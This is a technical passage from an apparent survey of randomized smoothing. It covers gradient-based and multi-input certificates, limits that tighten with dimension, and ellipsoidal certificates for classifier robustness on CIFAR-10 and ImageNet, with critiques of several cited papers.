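So far we have assumed we know the gradient G exactly. In practice we have to estimate it from the same noisy copies that give p, and the estimation error largely determines how much the certified set grows. Unless stated otherwise, the examples here use σ = 1 and p = 0.841, so p alone certifies a distance of 1 and the gradient's length is at most 0.242.

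### Measuring the gradient

To estimate G, Mohapatra and colleagues multiply each noise vector by ½ if f classifies the noisy copy as A and by −½ otherwise, then average the results. After N copies, each entry of the average is off by only about 1/(2√N), but there are d entries, so the whole error vector has length about ½√(d/N). For a CIFAR-10 image, the error has length 0.062 after 200,000 copies. For an ImageNet photograph, it still has length 0.17, not much shorter than the gradient, after 1.25 million copies.

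To hold this error constant, N must grow in proportion to d. Mohapatra and colleagues say that a useful estimate takes nearly a trillion copies for ImageNet, compared with ten billion for CIFAR-10, but they do not show the calculation. Ten billion copies would reduce the CIFAR-10 error to 0.0003, so their standard for a useful estimate seems to have been very strict.

Norm balls need only norms of G, but the length of the estimated vector is a poor estimate of ‖G‖₂, because the error adds to it: on ImageNet, a gradient of zero would appear to have length 0.17. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore split the copies into two groups of n, average each group separately to get G + e and G + e′, and take the inner product:

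(G + e)·(G + e′) = ‖G‖² + G·(e + e′) + e·e′.

The errors e and e′ are independent and average to zero, so the last two terms do not bias the result. The size of e·e′ is typically √d/(4n). For CIFAR-10 with n = 100,000 this is 0.00014, while ‖G‖² can be as large as 0.059. The number of copies now has to grow only with √d, so an ImageNet photograph, which has 49 times as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image, needs about seven times as many copies.

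Levine and colleagues use the same idea less efficiently. They pair each copy with one other and average the products, so 200,000 copies give 100,000 products. The inner product of two group averages uses all ten billion pairings across the groups. For a CIFAR-10 image with 200,000 copies, Levine and colleagues' error margin for ‖G‖² is about 1.8, more than ten times the largest value ‖G‖² can take for any p. With the same copies, Mohapatra and colleagues' method can bound the gradient's length at about 0.04 when the true gradient is zero.

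One step of their proof mistakenly uses a Gaussian with half the required variance, which makes the margin for e·e′ too small by a factor of √2. The interval should still hold in practice, because the proof also allows for a variance of 0.61 per entry and the true variance is at most 0.25.

The ℓ1 ball also requires ‖G‖∞, which can be estimated to within about 0.01 from 200,000 copies. The ℓ∞ ball requires ‖G‖₁, which has a much wider margin of error. For a CIFAR-10 image, this margin adds 0.11, nearly half of the steepest possible slope, to the estimated slope towards the worst corner. Using four million copies reduces the margin to 0.026.

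### What a linear classifier gains

The previous section's example was a linear classifier with 3,072 dimensions and a boundary at distance 1. The table extends this example to random gradients and to perturbations of the red channel, assuming exact measurements.

| Direction of the gradient | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius in the red channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured (p alone) | 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 1 |
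| Spread evenly over all entries | 55 | 1 | 0.018 | 1.7 |
| Random | about 15 | 1 | 0.023 | 1.7 |
| Along one red entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ℓ2 radius never changes. The ℓ1 radius improves when no single entry has much influence on the vote, and the ℓ∞ radius improves when a few entries have nearly all the influence. In a random direction, the influence is spread over many entries, which is much closer to the case that favors ℓ1. If the gradients of image classifiers also involve many pixels, we should expect clear gains for ℓ1 and for a single channel, and little gain for ℓ∞.

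Sampling error makes the large numbers in the table unattainable. The certified set is a half-space only if the gradient has exactly its maximum length. Even if f is linear, the confidence bounds from 200,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image guarantee only about 95% of that length, so the certificate must allow for a second boundary on the far side of x, about 2.8 away. The certified set extends furthest along the gradient (Proposition 2), so it contains nothing beyond that distance. This limits the ℓ1 radius to 2.8 instead of 55, and the ℓ∞ radius to 2.8/√d, or 0.05, instead of 1.

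### The experiments of 2020

Mohapatra and colleagues reused Cohen and colleagues' networks, trained with σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. They ran each network on 200,000 noisy copies per image for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet, with a failure probability of 0.001. The zeroth-order certificate used the same number of copies. They plot the results as certified accuracy against radius.

The curves follow the pattern of the linear classifier. On both datasets, certified accuracy rose clearly for ℓ1 perturbations and for ℓ2 perturbations of the red channel, but only marginally for general ℓ2 perturbations. For ℓ∞ perturbations, a separate CIFAR-10 trial with four million copies per image showed a small gain.

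Most of the improvement came at small radii. Images with large radii have p close to 1, and their gradients are too short to measure. At p = 0.99, the gradient can be at most 0.027 long, so a method that can only show that it is below 0.04 adds nothing. Mohapatra and colleagues also used the values they had observed with 1.25 million copies to calculate the guarantees for up to 6.4 million. In those calculations, the ℓ1 gains extended to larger radii, but not to the largest.

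For ℓ1 alone, uniform noise still outperformed the enlarged certificates. With Gaussian noise and p alone, the ℓ1 radius equals the ℓ2 radius, so ordinary ℓ2 results show the size of the gap. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Gaussian baseline with certified accuracy at radius 1 of 22% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. The uniform noise of Yang and colleagues reached 59% and 49% at the same ℓ1 radius. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that their method is the best choice when one network must resist several kinds of perturbation, because uniform noise does poorly in ℓ2. For example, with λ = 1, p = 0.9 and 3,072 entries, the certified set for uniform noise has an ℓ1 radius of 0.8, but along the diagonal it ends at a Euclidean distance of 0.018.

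The small ℓ2 gain reflects a mathematical limit, since Levine and colleagues proved that p and the gradient's length cannot guarantee a larger ℓ2 radius. On the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional dataset in which two classes wind around each other, they saw noticeable gains only for points with the other class on several sides. On handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, their gradient estimator needed ten million copies before the radii grew significantly.

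They therefore proposed an alternative that avoids estimating the gradient, called Gaussian dipole smoothing. For each noise vector ε, it runs f on both x + ε and x − ε. Let s be the probability that both copies get the label A, and m the probability that the first does and the second does not. At Euclidean distance r, the probability of A is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − r) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − r) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − s)/2) − r).

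If two opposite copies both get other labels, a perturbation cannot move towards both at once. The dimension does not appear in the formula or in the error of s and m. The radius stays at 1.00 for a linear classifier, but is 1.05 if the labels of opposite copies are independent and 1.40 if they always agree. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Levine and colleagues found modest improvements with a million copies, mostly for images whose certified radii were already small.

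### Limits that tighten with dimension

In 2020 three groups proved that certificates based on p alone must weaken as d grows, for every ℓp norm with an exponent above 2. The most important case is ℓ∞, where the radius shrinks like 1/√d.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise with independent entries drawn from one symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the base classifier adds up all d entries of its input and returns A if the total is below a threshold. The noise in this total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. Raising every entry by r moves the total by rd, so an r of order σ/√d is enough to change the vote. With two classes, σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and 3,072 entries, no such noise can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 0.064. Gaussian noise certifies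 0.021, about a third of that limit. Uniform noise on a cube does worse, with an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks like 1/d.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) ask how large the noise must be if any distribution is allowed. They require that, for any base classifier, the label stay the same within ℓ∞ distance r whenever the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than some fixed margin. Shifting the noise towards a corner of this cube-shaped region must then leave its distribution nearly unchanged, so the noise must spread widely in that direction. Adding up the spread along at least d/2 perpendicular directions of this kind shows that the average variance per pixel must grow in proportion to r²d.

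Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal for ℓ∞. This holds for the growth with d, but the constants in their theorem leave a wide gap. For an ℓ∞ radius of r = 8/255, a margin of 0.5 and a photograph with 150,528 entries, the theorem requires a standard deviation of at least 0.61 on average, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 18.

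The theorem of Yang and colleagues is the most general, since it even allows the noise distribution to depend on the input. It assumes that smoothing remains useful, meaning that for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier still gives them noticeably different probabilities after smoothing. The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions and shows that such a map cannot preserve ℓ∞ distances well in high dimension.

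I think the assumption that Yang and colleagues call very mild is a strong one for ℓ∞, because two images are at distance 1 if a single value changes from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant as d grows. It would hide such a change, but an all-black and an all-white image would still be easy to tell apart, since the Euclidean distance between them is √d.

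A remark by Cohen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) cites their observation that larger images can tolerate more noise. If we double an image's width and height by repeating pixels, averaging each block of four halves the noise, so σ can double without loss. The ℓ2 radius and √d then both double, so the ℓ∞ radius is unchanged. The limits are therefore most severe when the additional pixels contain details the classifier needs.

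Convexity cannot overcome these results. In their proof, Kumar and colleagues construct a classifier that is consistent with p and changes its label at a corner of the cube. That corner is outside the certified set, so the convex hull of certified points cannot contain it.

Measuring the gradient formally avoids these limits, because the proofs cover every base classifier with the given p, and the gradient rules out many of those classifiers. Yang and colleagues name additional information about the classifier as a way past the limits, and cite an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that uses many more statistics but runs 100 times slower. Mohapatra and colleagues add that no such limit can apply to a certificate that uses all the derivatives of p.

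With p and the gradient alone, however, the escape has little practical value in high dimension. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on the same photograph, the corners of the cube are at Euclidean distance 12.2. With σ = 1, the certified set can reach that far only if our measurements rule out a second boundary closer than about 12.2. The gradient lengths of a linear classifier and one with such a boundary differ by about 3 × 10⁻³³, which is too small to detect with any feasible number of samples. Increasing σ makes the distance smaller relative to the noise, but this also works with p alone.

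### Splitting the image in two

Xia and colleagues try to reduce the effect of dimension by smoothing two smaller images. Their dual randomized smoothing divides an image into 2 × 2 blocks. The two pixels on one diagonal of each block go into one sub-image, and the other two go into a second. Each sub-image has its own classifier and Gaussian noise, and the method returns the class with the highest sum of probabilities across the two classifiers.

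Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of A on the two sub-images, and δ₁ and δ₂ the parts of the perturbation that fall on them. A is certain to win if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ₁‖/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − ‖δ₂‖/σ) > 1.

Since Φ(a) + Φ(b) exceeds 1 exactly when a + b is positive, this is the same as

‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ < σ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

The left side is a norm of the whole perturbation, so the certified set is convex. The largest ℓ2 ball inside it has the radius that Xia and colleagues prove, the right side divided by √2. If p₁ and p₂ both equal the p of ordinary smoothing, this radius is √2 times the usual one. Xia and colleagues consider only ℓ2, but the same set has twice the usual ℓ1 radius and √2 times the usual ℓ∞ radius.

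These are constant factors, and the ℓ∞ radius still shrinks like 1/√d. At fixed σ and p, the ℓ2 radius of ordinary smoothing, σΦ⁻¹(p), does not depend on d. The paper describes it as shrinking like 1/√d too, but this happens only if σ falls at that rate, as it does in the paper's illustration.

The constant factor is still useful, because adjacent pixels are so similar that each classifier loses little by seeing only half of them. At ℓ2 radius 0.5, certified accuracy with ordinary noise training rose from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. With a diffusion model that removes noise before classification, it rose from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10. At radius 2, ordinary smoothing has zero certified accuracy in the paper's tables, but only because the largest σ tested was 0.5, which cannot certify a radius above 1.9 with 100,000 noisy copies.

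### Later work

Kumari and colleagues judge that gradient-based certificates add heavy computation to an already computationally intensive method, for bounded gains. The same noisy copies can be used to estimate both p and G, so most of the extra computation comes from needing more copies.

Several recent papers improve other parts of the method. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) obtains better ℓ2 certificates from tighter confidence intervals, using 10,000 copies per image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), unrelated to Xia and colleagues' method of the same name, varies the noise level from input to input. Zargarbashi and colleagues still write the certificate as a function of the class probability alone. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces sampling by approximating the network as linear near the input.

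For ℓ1 perturbations, that 2026 paper still uses the uniform noise of Yang and colleagues as a baseline. In 2020, they had already strengthened this baseline with stability training, which teaches a network to give similar outputs on an image and on its noisy copies. At ℓ1 radius 4, certified accuracy rose from 25% to 39% on ImageNet and from 18% to 28% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure rose to 33% with pre-training on additional images.

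## Can certificates from different inputs or noise levels be combined?

If g returns A throughout certified balls around x₁ and x₂, it returns A throughout their union. This holds for any number of balls, as long as they all belong to the same smoothed classifier. Overlapping balls must have the same label, because g gives each shared point only one label. The certified radius at x₁ then becomes the distance from x₁ to the nearest point outside the union.

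The convex hull of the balls need not be safe. In the two-ray example, the certificates at 2 and −2 were correct, but the label between them was different. The hull can also fail when the balls overlap. In the plane, let f return A on the two discs of radius 1 centred at (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0), and B elsewhere, with σ = 0.1. The exact certified radius at each centre is about 0.97, so the certified balls overlap and their hull contains (0, 0.9). But that point is 0.2, or two standard deviations, outside both discs, so the smoothed classifier returns B there.

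### The worst case for several inputs

Probabilities measured at several inputs can certify more than the union of the separate balls, because a single classifier has to match all of them. Suppose p₁, …, pₙ are lower bounds on the probability of A at x₁, …, xₙ, and we want the lowest possible probability of A at another input z. By the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst-case classifier returns A where

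q(y − z) ≤ k₁ q(y − x₁) + … + kₙ q(y − xₙ).

The multipliers are not negative, because every measurement is a lower bound. For Gaussian noise, dividing by the left side turns this into

1 ≤ Σ kᵢ exp( (xᵢ − z)·y/σ² + cᵢ ),

where the cᵢ do not depend on y. The sum is a convex function of y, so the points where it is below 1 form a convex set. The worst-case classifier returns A everywhere outside that set. With one input, the set is a half-space and so is its complement. With two or more, the region labelled A is usually not convex, so the convexity proof for first-order certificates fails at its first step.

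Suppose f, defined on the real line, returns B inside (−0.3, 0.3) and A outside it, and let σ = 1. At both 2 and −2, A has probability 0.966 and the certified radius is 1.83, so the two balls leave a gap between −0.17 and 0.17. For any z between the two inputs, the joint worst-case classifier returns B on an interval, and only (−0.3, 0.3) matches the probabilities at both inputs. The joint calculation therefore recovers the true probability of A everywhere between −2 and 2. This probability is at least 0.764, so the gap is certified too.

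For the two-ray classifier, the same calculation with measurements at 2 and −2 certifies the points from 0.93 to 3.01 and their mirror images, but not the hole between them. The certified set is not convex, so both the proof and the conclusion of the convexity theorem fail here.

### Double Bubble

In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) tried to enlarge the certified radius at an input by searching its neighbourhood for points with larger certified balls. They used three constructions.

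The simplest construction uses a point x₂ whose ball encloses the ball around x₁. If the ball around x₂ has radius r₂, it contains every point within r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖ of x₁. A gradient-based search tries to maximize this difference. The second construction adds a ball on the opposite side of x₁ from x₂, covering the point where the surface of the ball around x₂ is closest to x₁. The third uses the fact that brightness values lie between 0 and 1, so the parts of a ball's surface outside that range do not matter.

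The experiments used ResNet-18 networks, with 1,500 noisy copies per estimate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The certified radius grew for more than 80% of the Tiny-ImageNet inputs, by 5% on average. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method that rewards large certified radii, certified accuracy at a given radius rose by about 4 percentage points.

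### Why an enclosing ball cannot help

Salman and colleagues showed that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Levine and colleagues call this a Lipschitz property, meaning a limit on how fast a function can change. This limit also follows from the maximum length of the gradient of p, because the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p) is the gradient of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), so it changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. If the exact radii at x₁ and x₂ are r₁ and r₂, then

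r₂ ≤ r₁ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖, and therefore r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖ ≤ r₁.

With exact probabilities, an enclosing ball can at most match the radius at x₁, and it does so only when f is linear and x₂ lies directly away from the decision boundary. The same limit holds for the two-class radius that Cullen and colleagues use, ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Each Φ⁻¹ term changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the radius changes by at most 1 per unit of distance.

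Any gain from an enclosing ball must therefore come from estimation. With 1,000 copies and p = 0.9, the standard error of the estimated radius is 0.054σ. A search that tries ten nearby points with about the same p will typically find one whose estimate is 1.5 standard errors, or 0.08σ, above average. The reported radius, computed from a lower confidence bound with failure probability 0.001, is about 1.1σ, so the apparent gain is 7%. The search starts with steps of only 0.01, so it loses little distance.

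A lower confidence bound is deliberately below the true value, so some of this gain is harmless. But taking the largest of many bounds uses up that safety margin. If each bound fails with probability 0.001, the largest of ten can fail with probability up to 0.01. The published algorithm keeps the best result from all its iterations, and the paper describes no correction for this. A sound procedure would choose x₂ with one batch of noisy copies and certify it with a fresh batch.

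The standard error is 4% of the exact radius at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.6, so selection should produce larger percentage gains where votes are closer. Cullen and colleagues found larger gains on harder datasets and with more noise, which fits this explanation. They attribute the larger gains to the runner-up class, which gives the search more information when its probability is higher. That could help the search find good points, but it cannot make an enclosing ball exceed the Lipschitz limit.

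The extra computation would also be more useful at the original input. On Tiny-ImageNet, the slower version of the enclosing-ball search took 2.87 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 seconds for the ordinary certificate. Running 24 times as many noisy copies of x₁ would raise the radius in our example by 12%, from about 1.11σ to 1.25σ, with no loss of confidence.

### Several balls together

A group of balls can enlarge the radius despite the Lipschitz property. In the earlier example on the line, with A outside (−0.3, 0.3) and σ = 1, the certified radius is 0.72 at 0 and 1.06 at 1 and −1. The balls around 1 and −1 together cover everything from −2.06 to 2.06, so the radius at 0 rises to 2.06. If we also keep the ball around 0, we can move the outer centres to 3 and −3, and the radius at 0 becomes 5.75.

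This works because the surface of a ball on the line consists of two points, and one new ball covers each. In the plane, the surface is a circle. If the interval becomes a strip of the same width, with new balls centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their circles cross on the vertical axis only 0.34 from the origin. The new balls therefore don't cover the top and bottom of the original ball's surface, and the radius stays at 0.72.

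In two or more dimensions, no such pair helps for small steps from an input with zero gradient. Let σ = 1, and let r₁ be the radius at the input and r″ its second derivative along the line through the pair. At distance t the radius is about r₁ + ½r″t², and the two spheres meet at a distance of √(r(t)² − t²) from the input. This exceeds r₁ only if r₁r″ > 1. For a given p, the second derivative of p is largest when f returns A outside an interval (−a, a), in which case it equals 2aφ(a). That is less than the probability of the interval, 1 − p. Since the gradient is zero, r″ is the second derivative of p divided by φ(r₁), and a standard bound on normal tails gives 1 − p < φ(r₁)/r₁, so r₁r″ < 1. With a non-zero gradient, a pair can help, but the gain is tiny for nearly linear classifiers.

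More balls can cover more of the surface, but in high dimension the number needed is enormous. Suppose the balls near x₁ are no larger than the ball around x₁, and we want to increase the certified radius at x₁ by 5%. Multiplying a ball's radius by 1.05 multiplies its volume by 1.05ᵈ, which is about 10⁶⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image, so we would need at least that many balls. Larger neighbouring balls reduce the number, but they have to be available in every direction.

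Cullen and colleagues stop at two off-centre balls for a similar reason. They compare the problem to the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. This number is 12 in three dimensions, 240 in eight and 196,560 in 24. The comparison is only an analogy, because kissing numbers concern packing rather than covering, but the volume argument supports the same conclusion.

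### The edge of the image

The third construction can certify a larger radius. Let the inputs be points in the unit square, and let f be linear with its boundary at u = −0.2, outside the square. The radius at (0.1, 0.4) is 0.3, but the nearest point with a different label is not a valid input. The ball around (0.5, 0.4) has radius 0.7 and contains every point of the square within 0.5 of (0.1, 0.4), so the radius at (0.1, 0.4), counting only valid inputs, is at least 0.5.

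The printed formula, however, can certify too much. For each coordinate, it calculates the distance from x₁ to where the surface of the second ball crosses the nearer edge of the range, and takes the largest of these distances. This is correct only for an edge that cuts off the surface's nearest point to x₁, but the formula uses every edge that the ball reaches.

For a linear classifier with its boundary at u = 0.05, the exact radii at x₁ = (0.4, 0.3) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.3) are 0.35 and 0.45. The second ball crosses the bottom edge of the square, so the formula gives a radius of 0.381 at x₁. But the point (0.03, 0.3), which is inside the square and only 0.37 from x₁, has a different label. An image has thousands of coordinates, and a ball often reaches the edge of the range in many of them, so there are many irrelevant edges that the maximum could come from.

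### Adding higher derivatives

We can measure more derivatives of p at one input instead of measuring p at more inputs. If we measure the second derivatives as well as p and its gradient, the certified set may no longer be convex.

The two-ray classifier shows this exactly. Place the input at the origin, let α and β be the ends of the interval where f returns B, and let S be the region outside it, where f returns A. The values of p, p′ and p″ at the input determine the integrals of h(y)q(y), y h(y)q(y) and y² h(y)q(y). If another base classifier h has the same three values, then

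∫ (y − α)(y − β) (1_S − h) q dy = 0.

Both (y − α)(y − β) and 1_S − h are at least zero on S and at most zero inside the interval, so their product is never negative. Hence h must equal 1_S almost everywhere. Three numbers at a single input determine the whole classifier, and the certified set is the true region, including its hole. Convexity can therefore fail once a certificate uses second derivatives.

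For other classifiers with a non-convex true region, the certified sets may stay convex to higher orders, but they must become non-convex at some finite order. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the Taylor series of a Gaussian-smoothed probability converges to it everywhere, so all the derivatives at one input together determine the smoothed classifier. The conclusion about finite orders also requires that the certified sets approach the true region.

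Suppose two base classifiers agree on p and all its derivatives up to order m, and let n = m + 1. The n-th derivative of the Gaussian density along a line is the density multiplied by a Hermite polynomial and divided by σⁿ, and the mean square of that polynomial is n!. The n-th derivative of the difference between the two smoothed probabilities is therefore at most √(n!)/σⁿ. By Taylor's theorem, at distance r from the input the two probabilities differ by at most

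(r/σ)ⁿ / √(n!).

This tends to zero as n grows, for every r. If A's true probability at some perturbed input is above ½, its guaranteed probability there is also above ½ once m is large enough. The certified sets therefore grow with m, and their union is the true region. If every certified set were convex, the union would be convex too, because any two of its points would lie in one of the sets, along with the segment between them. So when the true region is not convex, some certified set of finite order is not convex.

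These derivatives are hard to measure. The matrix of second derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million distinct entries, and the previous section showed how hard it is to measure even the 3,072 entries of the gradient.

### Changing the noise

Certificates for different noise levels describe different smoothed classifiers, even if they share the same base classifier. Take the two-ray example again, where f returns B only on (−1, 1). At the input 0, smoothing with σ = 1 gives B. With σ = 3, A has probability 0.74 and a certified radius of 1.92. That radius is correct for the second smoothed classifier, but a user who deploys the first gets B at 0. We cannot add the second ball to the certificates of the first. (Methods that choose σ separately for each input need their own proof, discussed in the next section.)

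*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) keeps the noise that defines the smoothed classifier fixed and uses other noise distributions only as probes to learn about f. The worst-case classifier must then match f's probability of A under every probe as well as under the smoothing noise, so adding a probe can enlarge the certified set but never shrink it.

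They show how much a single distribution can miss by using uniform noise on an ℓ2 ball and a cone-shaped decision boundary with its tip at the input. As the cone containing B narrows to nothing, the true probability of A approaches 1 everywhere, but the certificate guarantees only a probability equal to the fraction of the ball that overlaps its shifted copy. In 3,072 dimensions, shifting the ball by one fifth of its radius leaves an overlap of less than one ten-millionth of its volume.

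Ettedgui and colleagues tested whether real networks leave similar room for improvement by comparing two uniform distributions of slightly different radii on CIFAR-10. If the probability of A rises with the radius, this proves that the single-noise certificate is not the best possible. The estimated probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This is weak evidence, because sampling error alone would make about half of the estimates rise even if the two probabilities were equal.

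In their main theorem, Ettedgui and colleagues cover space with a fine grid of small cubes and use uniform noise on each cube as a probe. If f returns A with probability 1 on a cube, almost every point in that cube has label A. As the grid becomes finer, the guaranteed probability approaches the true one for any smoothing noise, so the certified set approaches the true region, whatever its shape. But the number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension, and dividing each axis once for a CIFAR-10 image gives 2³⁰⁷² of them. If we know in advance that the boundary is a cone, two probes are enough to find its angle. The researchers did not turn the general method into a working certificate, mainly because the multipliers of the worst-case classifier are hard to compute.

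Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a practical version with one probe in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. They smooth with generalized Gaussian noise, which has the same average squared length as ordinary Gaussian noise but varies much more in length. The probe is either the same noise restricted to vectors no longer than a limit T, or the same kind of noise with a smaller σ.

Li and colleagues prove that if f returns A for all noise up to a length that covers some fixed share of the Gaussian noise, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d in sufficiently high dimension. For an ImageNet photograph, this is 7.8σ. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as the dimension grows, which no certificate based on p alone can achieve. But the proof requires certainty that f returns A for all noise up to that length. A finite sample can show only that exceptions are rare,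 and they find that this small uncertainty quickly suppresses the √d growth.

The experiments used 50,000 noisy copies for the smoothing noise and 50,000 for the probe, and compared the result with an ordinary certificate that used all 100,000 for the smoothing noise. For networks trained with noise alone, certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 2 rose from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet. The smoothed classifier was the same in both cases, so the extra information helps. However, ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training still did about as well or slightly better.

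These two probes and the smoothing noise are all centred on the input and symmetric in every direction. The measurements therefore contain no information about direction, and the certified set depends only on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. With many probes, the set need not be a single ball. If the probes showed that f returns A near the input and far from it, but B in a shell between, the certified set would have a shell-shaped gap.

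### Combining finished certificates

Another option is to compute several certificates and keep the largest. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) does this with different formulas at the same input, and reports certifying 9% more samples at σ = 1. This is valid if all the formulas apply to the same smoothed classifier and their confidence bounds hold simultaneously. The paper's comparison uses the Gaussian radius based on p alone, which is small when the votes are spread over many classes. If each noisy copy casts one whole vote, no valid formula based only on the probabilities of the top two classes can give a larger radius than the two-class radius of Cohen and colleagues.

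*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) combines two smoothed classifiers into a hybrid, one with Gaussian noise for ℓ2 perturbations and one with uniform noise for ℓ1. If both return the same label, the hybrid returns it with the larger of their ℓ1 radii and the larger of their ℓ2 radii. If only one abstains, the hybrid uses the other's label and radii. If both abstain or their labels differ, the hybrid abstains.

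On CIFAR-10, this raised the average certified ℓ1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 for one network and from 0.769 to 0.823 for another, with misclassified images counted as zero. The average ℓ2 radius did not change. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 59.3% to 60.3% for the first network and from 44.5% to 45.1% for the second.

The larger radius gives a weaker guarantee than usual. Suppose both classifiers return A at x, and a perturbation lies within the Gaussian certificate but outside the uniform one. The Gaussian-smoothed classifier still returns A, but the other may switch to B. With exact votes, the hybrid then abstains instead of returning B. With a finite sample, the Gaussian vote may be too close to decide near the edge of its ball, and the hybrid returns B if the uniform vote is clearly for B. To guarantee that the hybrid keeps returning A, we need the smaller of the two radii.

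The convex hull of the hybrid's ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls is not certified either, even though each ball comes from a convex certified set. A perturbation in the hull but outside both balls may change both votes to B, in which case the hybrid would return B with no sign of disagreement.

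## Which smoothing methods certify shapes other than ℓp balls?

An ℓp ball treats all entries of an input alike, which describes many attackers poorly. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford et al., 2021) gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can pad a program file with extra bytes to change some of the features that a detector reads, but must leave others alone or the program stops working. The paper therefore replaces the ball with the set of perturbations δ for which ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω reflects how features vary together or how much each one matters. If Ω is invertible and the norm is ℓ2, this set is an ellipsoid. Randomized smoothing can also certify ellipsoids if we stretch the noise to match.

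### Gaussian noise with unequal variances

Let the noise have covariance matrix Σ, with the variances of the entries on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. If Σ is invertible, we can write the noise as Σ^(1/2)s, where s has independent standard normal entries. Define a new classifier f̃(v) = f(Σ^(1/2)v). Then

f(x + δ + Σ^(1/2)s) = f̃(Σ^(−1/2)x + Σ^(−1/2)δ + s),

so smoothing f with the stretched noise is the same as smoothing f̃ with ordinary Gaussian noise of σ = 1. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues covers every δ with ‖Σ^(−1/2)δ‖ < Φ⁻¹(p), or

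δᵀΣ⁻¹δ < Φ⁻¹(p)².

This is an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors of Σ. Along each axis it extends Φ⁻¹(p) times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Because the change of coordinates is reversible, the ellipsoid is the entire set that can be certified from p alone, as the ball is when the variances are equal.

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, prove the same result with a Lipschitz argument. If √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) measures distance, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, use a change of coordinates, which works for any noise. If an invertible matrix stretches the noise, it stretches the certified set in the same way, and a stretched convex set is still convex. Uniform noise on a box with half-widths λ₁, …, λ_d, for example, certifies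 the stretched ℓ1 ball

|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d < 2p − 1.

Eiras and colleagues also cover true mixtures of K Gaussians. If αᵢ is the share of noise vectors that come from the Gaussian with covariance Σᵢ, they certify the ellipsoid

α₁ δᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ + … + α_K δᵀΣ_K⁻¹δ ≤ (2p − 1)²/(2π).

Narrow Gaussians have a large Σᵢ⁻¹, which keeps this ellipsoid small, as it must be. The radius of Rostermundt and Anderson lacks this safeguard. The ellipsoid is only part of the certified set, which can be nonconvex when the noise is a mixture. The ellipsoid is also smaller than the proof allows, because the proof bounds each component's slope by √(2/π) but then uses √(π/2) instead.

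For a two-dimensional example, let p = 0.9 and let the noise have standard deviations 0.25 and 1. The certified ellipse extends 0.32 along the first axis and 1.28 along the second, and its area is 1.29. Its guaranteed ℓ2 radius is 0.32, the radius of the largest disc inside it. At the same p, noise with standard deviation 0.5 in both directions certifies a disc with the same area but twice the guaranteed ℓ2 radius, 0.64.

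In practice p changes with the noise. Suppose f returns A on a vertical strip of width 1, with x in the middle. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions, p is 0.68 and the certified radius is 0.24. If the standard deviation is 0.25 across the strip and 1 along it, p rises to 0.954, and the certified ellipse extends 0.42 from x across the strip and 1.69 along it. This ellipse contains the whole disc because the noise is small in the direction where f is sensitive and large in the direction where it is not.

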